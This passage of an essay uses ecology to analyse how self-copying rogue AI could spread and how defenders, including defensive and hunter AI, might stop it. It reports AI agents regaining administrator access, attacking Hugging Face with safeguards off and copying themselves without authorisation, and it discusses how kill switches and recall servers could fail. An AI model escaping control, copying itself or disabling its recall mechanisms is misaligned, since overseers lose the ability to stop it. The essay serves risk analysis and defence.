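### Whether copies would inherit what they learn

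Evolution requires inherited differences, and computers rarely introduce any when they copy files. A thousand exact copies of a model would all have the same weaknesses, so a method that found one copy might find all of them. Tawny crazy ants may have had a similar problem, since their genetic similarity seems to have helped the disease spread.

Copies could still diverge if they retrained themselves, changed the software around the model, or kept notes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes several ways AI systems could adapt. In Darwinian evolution, selection acts on variants that already exist. In Lamarckian evolution, later models or agents inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. In agent-directed evolution, agents also decide where to search for improvements.

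Training is already somewhat Lamarckian. *Instrumental succession* points out that language models absorb the habits of expression that people use most often, so what people learn to say becomes part of the model. For a spreading AI, it matters more that one copy could learn something and pass it to the others. Most organisms can't do this. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares it to bacteria acquiring antibiotic resistance by taking up genes from unrelated lineages instead of waiting for the right mutation.

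The best argument that AI could adapt faster than any invader in the earlier cases is that its copies could share what they learn. The rabbits' resistance spread only as fast as rabbits bred, but a copy that found a new way into computers could pass it to every other copy within minutes, if it could reach them. Something like this happened at OpenAI in July, when agents used material that earlier agents had left on a server to regain administrator access. The models themselves hadn't changed, and this all happened on OpenAI's own system.

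Boudry regards much of the talk about AI deceiving people as confused. *What Does AI Want?* argues that a moth with deceptive wing markings benefits from deceiving birds, because moths that fool more birds leave more offspring, whereas a language model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. This distinction is useful for judging whether today's models have selfish goals. It matters much less for whether enemies would accumulate, because defenders have to remove the copies whatever the reason they spread, as with the Conficker worm, which had no goals.

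### Whether defenders can update everywhere at once

Defenders can share what they learn too. When a security company learns to recognise a program, it can send that knowledge to millions of computers in a day. No native animal could do this. When red-bellied blacksnakes in one part of Australia evolved resistance to toad poison, that resistance did not protect snakes elsewhere.

In practice, updates are slow and don't reach every computer, as the 2025 patching figures showed. If an update reaches 95% of a million vulnerable computers in a day, copies can still run on the other 50,000. Defenders and a self-copying AI might learn equally fast, but defenders would have to persuade or wait for thousands of separate owners to install updates before using what they had learned.

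The difference would be smaller if the copies needed rented computers. A few large companies own many of the machines that can run advanced models, and each can change the rules for all its customers at once.

### Whether an AI has a native range

An AI's closest equivalent to a native range is its developer's computers, where staff monitor it and can switch it off. A copy that got out would escape those controls, but it would also lose the expensive machines and free electricity its developer had provided, which might slow it down.

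Evaluators could test for enemy release much as ecologists do. They could give the same model the same copying task with its usual safeguards on and then off, both on its developer's system and on a realistic outside network. The results would show how much of the model's success depended on losing those safeguards.

Boudry finds it reassuring that AI has no wild past. Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI might be approaching a "Wuhan moment", a reference to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had been evolving to infect animals for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has always been domesticated. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that he had misread the comparison. They meant that people had known all the conceivable routes to such a disease and could have restricted them.

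Boudry is probably right to doubt that anyone knew all the routes. But his original objection isn't strong, because design can replace evolution. The Conficker worm had no wild ancestors, and it infected millions of computers because someone wrote it to do so. An AI that already had detailed knowledge of computer security wouldn't need to acquire it through evolution.

### Who the enemies would be

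Several groups could reduce the number of copies, and each has its own weakness.

| Possible enemy | How it could reduce the number of copies | What might hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Security teams | Find and remove copies, and repair the weaknesses that let them in | Too few people and slow repairs |
| Cloud providers, which rent out computers | Close accounts and switch off machines | Copies that pay their bills are customers |
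| Police | Seize servers, freeze money and arrest people who help the AI | National borders, and an AI that doesn't fear arrest |
| Other AI systems | Hunt for copies, if people build them to do so | They may make mistakes or cause harm themselves |

AI systems that only compete with the copies for the same computers don't count as enemies. A computer's owner gains little when one intruder replaces another, just as a lake benefits little when quagga mussels replace zebra mussels.

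Enemies could also appear among the copies. The ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how the programs became shorter and copied themselves faster, and how parasites then appeared that needed other programs to reproduce. Parasites of those parasites followed, along with ways of becoming immune. Enemies therefore accumulated in Tierra without anyone introducing them. But Tierra's parasites didn't free any memory for the computer's owner, and parasites of a self-copying AI might not either.

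Predators tend to multiply when prey is plentiful, because well-fed predators have more young. In the earlier equation for an invader and its enemies, that would make P grow with N. Human defenders respond instead to alarm and money. A spreading AI that caused obvious damage would probably attract a lot of funding for defense quickly, while one that did little visible harm might attract almost none.

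Defenders can also disappear when the threat seems to be over. Predators starve when prey becomes scarce, and security programmes can run out of money, as FireEye's effort against the Srizbi botnet did. If defenders repeatedly stopped too early, self-copying AI could go through a series of booms instead of one boom and a lasting bust.

### Chips, money and accounts

A self-copying AI needs resources as well as freedom from enemies. Rohlf stresses that copying a large language model is different from copying a computer worm, which is small and can run on almost any computer it infects. A large model needs a lot of memory, storage and specialised chips. A copy could rent these with money it earned or stole, or break into machines that already have them.

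The need for specialised chips lowers the carrying capacity, K. If 100 million computers are vulnerable but only one in 1,000 can run the model, K is 100,000. That limits the damage but gives defenders little extra time. One copy becomes 100,000 after about 17 doublings and 100 million after about 27. If copies double every week, they reach the limit after about four months instead of six.

Defenders might slow the spread more by making it slightly harder for copies to earn money than by hunting them individually. Suppose, using invented figures, that each copy earns $60 a day, pays $50 a day to rent its computer, and needs $300 to set up a new copy. The $10 it saves each day pays for a new copy every 30 days. If every copy immediately puts its savings toward new copies, the population doubles about every three weeks. Cutting earnings by 8%, to $55, doubles that time to six weeks, and at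 $50 the growth stops. This method does nothing about copies on stolen machines.

Checking customers' accounts helps only if cloud providers want to turn copies away, and a provider expected to act as an enemy could instead help the AI spread. Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, imagines a provider that notices suspicious activity on its machines, realises that an advanced AI is renting them, and sells the model instead of reporting it.

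Ånestrand's scenario is a story supported by its author's forecasts, so it isn't evidence about what will happen. In it, the first wave of self-copying AI starts in mid-2026 and reaches about 100,000 copies by November and a million by around April 2027. That is one doubling every six or seven weeks. By mid-2027 there are only 1.7 million, partly because Ånestrand assumes that limited resources and efforts to shut copies down slow the growth. Governments can't remove every copy without closing most data centres, so they target the most harmful first. A stolen, more capable model also replaces most of the earlier copies, much as quagga mussels replaced zebra mussels in many lakes.

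The scenario is useful for thinking through how people might respond, but none of the known incidents of 2026 looks like the start of such a wave.

In 2024, Rohlf thought self-copying was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, largely because no model could find and exploit weaknesses in real time. The 2026 incidents have made that reason out of date. His points about chips and money still hold, but they are more about how fast and how far an AI could spread than about whether it could start.

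### When copies work together

A small group of copies might fail where a large one would succeed. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models a population in which copies try to break into computers and use the resources they gain to set up more copies. If each copy works alone, the population grows only when the individual copies are capable enough, but if they work together, it takes off only once it exceeds a certain size.

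A much simpler version shows why. Suppose the rate at which each copy produces new ones rises in proportion to the number of copies, N, because they share the work, and defenders remove a fixed share, m, each day:

dN/dt = N(cN − m)

Here c measures how much each extra copy helps the others, and a group grows only if it has more than m/c copies. If c is 0.001 and m is 0.05, the threshold is 50 copies, so a group of 40 shrinks by 1% a day and a group of 60 grows by 1% a day. If defenders double their efforts, raising m to 0.1, the threshold rises to 100 and the group of 60 shrinks by 4% a day. The same effort would not stop a group of 200 from growing. Ecologists call this kind of threshold an Allee effect, and they see it in animals that struggle to find mates or to hunt when there are few of them.

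Nobody knows where the threshold would be for real AI systems. *Ecology of AI Agents* presents a toy model meant to give people a common way to discuss the problem, not to make precise predictions. The model makes Boudry's gradual arms race seem less likely, because an AI population that had been declining for months could suddenly start growing quickly if a few more copies joined it or if defenders relaxed.

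Working together also puts the copies at risk because they have to communicate. Defenders who find the channel can learn about many copies at once, as investigators did from the OpenAI agents' message board.

### Tests of self-copying

Boudry thinks that uncontrolled evolution of AI is further off than Müller and colleagues suggest, as he also argued in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). Their reply in July cites two sets of experiments. In those reported in 2025, AI systems copied themselves without anyone explicitly asking them to. In those from 2026, models exploited weaknesses in other computers and copied themselves there without authorisation. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that neither result is a product of evolution, but argue that such abilities make uncontrolled evolution possible.

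In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, AI models' success rate on self-copying tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute cautions that this doesn't mean models could copy themselves under real conditions.

That caution matters because success rates on separate tasks can overstate the chance of completing the whole job. If copying takes four steps and a model manages each one 60% of the time, it completes all four in about 13% of attempts. Over ten independent attempts, it would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once, but a defender might notice the first few failures and block further attempts.

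A test without defenders, like raising a pest in a cage without predators, indicates only how fast the population could grow unchecked. A better test would put the model on a realistic network, where people and software remove copies as they would in practice, and measure whether copies appear faster than they disappear. The network would need to be thoroughly isolated, because some test environments failed badly this year.

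### Deciding when to act

Müller and colleagues want to act before the evidence is clearer. They cite the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that avoiding a new technology can also do harm, as when countries rejected nuclear power and kept burning fossil fuels. But he accepts that truly catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, and he supports a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents, so he and Müller's group disagree less in practice than it first appears.

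A ban still needs a definition of what it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the line between breeder and ecosystem scenarios will be hard to enforce until someone defines it in measurable terms. They want regulators to assess both what a model can do and whether the whole system around it can evolve.

Ecology may supply some of the measurements. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems, to illustrate a method that regulators could develop further.

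Epidemiologists measure how a disease spreads by the average number of new cases that each case causes. Defenders against self-copying AI could use the same measure, counting the average number of new copies that each copy makes before it is removed. If that number is 1.2, a population of 1,000 grows to about 6,200 in ten rounds of copying. If it is 0.8, the population falls to about 107. Defenders would probably underestimate the number at first, because the copies they found quickly would have had the least time to make new ones.

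## Defensive AI: from the Welchia worm to AI built to stop other AI

To stop a self-copying AI from spreading, defenders may have to remove copies faster than people can. They could use software to do this, an approach someone tried more than 20 years ago.

### A worm that removed another worm

In August 2003, while the Blaster worm was spreading among Windows computers, an unknown author released a second worm, known as Welchia or Nachi, that entered through the same weakness. ITWeb reported that it deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. It found new machines by sending pings, short messages that check whether a computer is switched on.

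The pings caused most of the trouble. One copy sending 100 pings a second might go unnoticed, but 2,000 copies inside one company would send 200,000 a second. Staff at some large companies couldn't reach critical parts of their networks, and a manager at the security company Symantec complained that Welchia was keeping administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. Theresa Rowe (2003), in *Re: Urgent: Welchi/Nachi worm and ICMP*, told other universities that the pings had effectively stopped all traffic at hers, though a power cut had added to the problem. According to Smarter MSP, a company blog, Welchia also shut down the US Navy's unclassified network.

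Microsoft warned in *Virus alert about the Nachi worm (826234)* that the worm installed the patch improperly. Symantec rated Welchia 4 out of 5 for severity, according to Bekker (2003) in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*.

Welchia had much in common with a poorly tested biological control agent. It spread by itself, nobody could recall it, and it entered machines that didn't have Blaster. It would probably have passed a test of whether it removed Blaster, just as wolfsnails passed the test of eating giant African snails. The harm came from the way it searched for machines, which wouldn't have shown up in a test on one or two computers.

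Defensive AI could repeat these mistakes, but not all of it would spread like Welchia. Some tools find and repair flaws, and others detect intruders and shut them down. But some proposed AI would copy itself across the internet to hunt a self-copying AI or take over the computers it runs on.

### AI that finds and repairs flaws

The best controlled test of automated repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, completed in August 2025. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, and seven teams entered AI systems to find and patch them. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, reports that the systems worked without human help. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

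Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. These are combined totals, so any single system probably did worse.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C, a language common in operating systems. Six flaws are too few to show that C is harder for the systems, especially since they did about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws.

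DARPA's cost of $152 per task could be mistaken for the cost of patching a flaw, but a task could also be proving that a flaw existed or assessing a bug report. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws, planted or real, that at least one system patched. That is more than 40 times the cost per task, though it could still be a bargain for a serious flaw.

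A quick patch also helps only once people install it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* quotes a US health research official as saying that health care takes an average of 491 days to patch a flaw. Even if AI wrote every patch in 45 minutes, most of that delay might remain.

### Early access for defenders

AI companies have since given defenders early access to models that are good at finding software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which let about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview on their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

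Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious. They confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Patches took two weeks on average, but that average leaves out the slowest ones if it covers only finished patches.

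The backlog has since grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public record of these open-source findings. Between early September and early November, the total rose from 26,153 to 37,966, while the number marked as fixed rose from 202 to 217. cURL's developers rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all of low severity.

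The whole project produced more than the 217 fixes that *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports, because Mozilla's fixes alone exceed that number. The record also leaves out some repairs to open-source software, and VulnCheck itself traced 442 officially listed flaws to Anthropic. But even a large undercount wouldn't change the conclusion that Anthropic finds flaws in open-source software much faster than maintainers fix them.

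OpenAI reports far more repairs from its programme, Daybreak. *Daybreak* (2026) says the company's Codex Security tool had scanned more than 30,000 collections of code by June. People had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had judged another 500,000 to be fixed. These are OpenAI's own counts, and they don't separate dangerous flaws from trivial ones, so they don't show that Daybreak is more effective than Glasswing.

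The difference may depend more on who does the fixing than on which model they use. Customers of Anthropic's repair tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which Anthropic attributes mostly to companies fixing their own code. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers who first have to check a stranger's report. OpenAI therefore pays security experts to check findings and patches before maintainers see them. In its first five days, OpenAI's project produced hundreds of issues to review and dozens of accepted patches.

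### Repairs that break things

Installing more patches also makes it more likely that one will break something. Suppose each patch has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage at a large organisation. The chance of at least one outage in a month is about 1% if the organisation installs ten patches, and about 45% if it installs 600.

Patches seem to have caused outages in November 2026. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. That month, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). According to Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, Senator Mark Warner blamed the outages on the rush to fix flaws that AI had found.

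The evidence is good for the NSA but weaker for the others. Associated Press' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the NSA's outage to patches for PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Microsoft denied that AI or agents caused its outage. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports that a network change exposed a defect in a fix Microsoft began installing over the summer. The FAA had a network malfunction, and nobody has shown that it involved an urgent security patch.

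An outage at a bank or an airport can do more harm than leaving the flaw unpatched would have done, especially if no attacker was using that flaw. Organisations could reduce this risk by patching the most dangerous flaws first and testing the other patches before installing them, though some machines would stay vulnerable for longer.

### AI that detects and shuts down intruders

Repairs don't remove a self-copying AI from machines it has already entered, so defenders also need to detect copies and shut them down. OpenAI is putting its cyber models into other companies' security products, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Approved defenders can also use its models to analyse malicious software and respond to intrusions with fewer refusals, which should help with the problem Hugging Face had in July.

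There are far fewer measured results for detection than for repair. Anthropic describes a bank that used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but one success doesn't show how often the model misses an intruder or flags an innocent customer.

For a self-copying AI, the share of computers that defenders monitor could matter more than how quickly they act. Suppose each copy makes one new copy a day and is equally likely to land on any vulnerable machine. Suppose also that a copy lasts half a day on the 60% of machines with a detection system and ten days on the rest. The average copy makes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 10, or 4.3 new copies. If the detection systems removed copies instantly, the average would fall only to 4, because nearly all the new copies come from unmonitored machines.

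If defenders instead kept the half-day delay but watched 95% of the machines, the average would fall just below one and the AI would start to decline. Giving a faster model to organisations that already have good security might therefore do less than giving an ordinary one to those that have none. OpenAI has promised $1 billion of subsidised Daybreak access over six months for local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others that provide essential services. That should help, but it won't reach all of the kind of neglected computers that kept Conficker spreading.

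### AI that spreads to hunt other AI

A defensive AI that copied itself could reach machines whose owners do nothing to protect them. Vermeer (2025) examines this idea for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He considers an extreme case in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens imminent catastrophe.

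Vermeer describes two kinds of AI that could spread in response to a rogue AI. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would act as ecological competitors, copying themselves onto as many computers as possible and wasting processing time so that less is left for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would act as an enemy in the ecological sense, finding the rogue AI on infected machines and removing it.

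The vermin would need to break into computers and keep changing themselves to survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them, so they are an odd fit for Vermeer's own category of tools with little or no independence. They could also be very wasteful. If only one computer in 1,000 could run the rogue AI, vermin that spread everywhere would break into 999 computers that couldn't run it for every one that could.

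A hunter/killer AI would be more selective, but Vermeer doubts that people could make it both strong enough to win and safe enough to control. Restrictions that keep it obedient might also make it lose to an unrestricted opponent. Its best advantage is that defenders could run it in data centres they legally control, while the rogue AI would have to steal most of its computing power.

That advantage would matter most at the start. Suppose the rogue AI has 1,000 copies and doubles every four days, while hunters double every two. If defenders release a single hunter, the hunters take about 40 days to catch up, and by then there are about a million of each. If defenders start 1,000 hunters in their own data centres, the hunters match the rogue AI's numbers from the first day.

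Vermeer compares these tools with two other drastic options. One is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. He estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse. Buildings might still protect many computers, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. The other is to shut down the internet, which would require control of many organisations in many countries. A shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would have to clean up without the internet.

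He considers AI tools more likely to work than either of these, but calls them highly speculative. He finds no option reliable and concludes that preventing such a crisis is the most important thing. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. If a self-copying AI had not yet spread worldwide, those measures would probably be safer than releasing another AI to hunt it.

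### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

Defenders have some advantages. They can read the source code of their own programs, use large amounts of computing power legally, and get new models early. Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* reports that a Microsoft tool checked suspected flaws in Linux in about 22 minutes each, for an average of $3.60. It also cites a Google report that found attackers had used only about 0.2% of the flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026.

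Two of these points are weaker than they sound. Anyone can read open-source code, so defenders have no special access to much of the software that runs the internet. 0.2% of 100,000 flaws is still 200, and Conficker first spread widely through just one flaw.

Early access helps only if people install the repairs before attackers get similar models. A six-month lead does not help a hospital that takes 491 days to install a patch. The lead may also be short. AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* reports that two security companies, using models from different AI companies, found the same serious flaws in PHP within days of each other in August. The emergency patches did not come out until October, and attackers with a similar model could have found the flaws before then.

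When different searchers keep finding the same flaws, each repair is also more valuable, because it probably removes a flaw an attacker would have found. About 1,670 of Glasswing's findings were duplicates, which is some evidence of this overlap. But that is only 4.4% of the total, and most findings are still unpublished, so nobody knows how often defenders and attackers find the same flaws.

Attackers benefit from slow repairs and from needing only one way in. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, defenders fix 95, and an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each of the remaining five. The attacker then has a 67% chance of finding at least one. Attackers can also learn from the repair process. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which makes it harder to keep the flaw secret until a patch is ready (described in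 InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026).

Some signs suggest that attackers are already gaining. AI Central, citing Google, reports that attackers began using an average of 11 previously unknown flaws a month in 2026, up from eight in 2025, with 22 in August. But the August figure could be a fluke, and the increase doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI.

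The argument that an attacker needs only one flaw applies better to a spy than to a self-copying AI. A spy may succeed by getting into one important computer, but a self-copying AI has to keep finding vulnerable machines, as the Conficker worm did, so defenders can stop it without fixing every one.

On the present evidence, AI probably helps defenders most where one organisation writes and runs its own software and can update it quickly. It probably helps attackers most against software that a few volunteers maintain and thousands of organisations install. A self-copying AI could survive on machines that are slow to get updates, even while the best-defended companies became much harder to break into.

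### How defensive AI could be turned, and how to limit it

A model that is good at defence is usually good at attack too. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of how models handle requests that attackers might also make, such as for ways to get past a login. The company's specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of the requests, while its ordinary model completed 1.5%. Someone who stole an approved defender's account would therefore gain a capable attack tool. OpenAI now requires individual users to log in with a physical security key and monitors what they do.

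Defensive AI could also do harm without an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had some of their usual safeguards switched off.

The simplest precaution is to limit which computers a tool may touch and what it may do there. OpenAI recommends isolating its cyber models from important systems and the open internet, and listing exactly which systems they may use and which actions they may take. It also encourages customers to use software that checks risky actions before the model carries them out. A hunter that breaks into strangers' computers can't work within such limits, but a repair tool can, because the owner has allowed it in.

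Developers should check what a tool does beyond its target, as host-specificity testing does. For a program like Welchia, that means running it on a large isolated network and measuring the traffic, crashes and failed repairs it causes, as well as counting the intruders it removes.

A limited lifetime would also help. Welchia's author set the worm to delete itself on 1 January 2004, which no one could do with a wolfsnail. But an expiry date can't stop someone from changing the program and releasing it again. A new version of Welchia that used three weaknesses appeared in 2004, according to DShield's *port 135 spikes, Lovegate, Welchia.K, Mailbag, Unix Security*.

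An AI that could rewrite itself might also lose its expiry date by accident. In a large population, a few copies probably would, and once the date passed, only those copies would remain and could start spreading again. Developers could reduce this risk by not letting the AI change or copy itself, but Vermeer thinks digital vermin would need both abilities to compete.

Defenders could instead require each copy to get permission from a central server every day to keep running. They could then recall the tool by refusing permission, provided that no copy could remove the check. But the rogue AI might disable all the hunters at once by attacking the server or cutting off access to it. Vermeer raises the same problem with a built-in kill switch and suggests that the switch might be optional in a crisis. Leaving it out may be reasonable if the alternative is an imminent catastrophe, but in less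 serious cases a hunter that nobody can recall looks too much like a second self-copying AI.

Recall works better if defenders release a tool in stages, because they can catch a mistake before it affects many computers. Suppose an update disables one computer in 500. If defenders try it on 1,000 computers first, they have an 86% chance of seeing at least one failure and will lose about two machines. If they install it on 100 million at once, they will lose about 200,000. But if a self-copying AI doubles every day, a three-day trial leaves defenders facing eight times as many copies.
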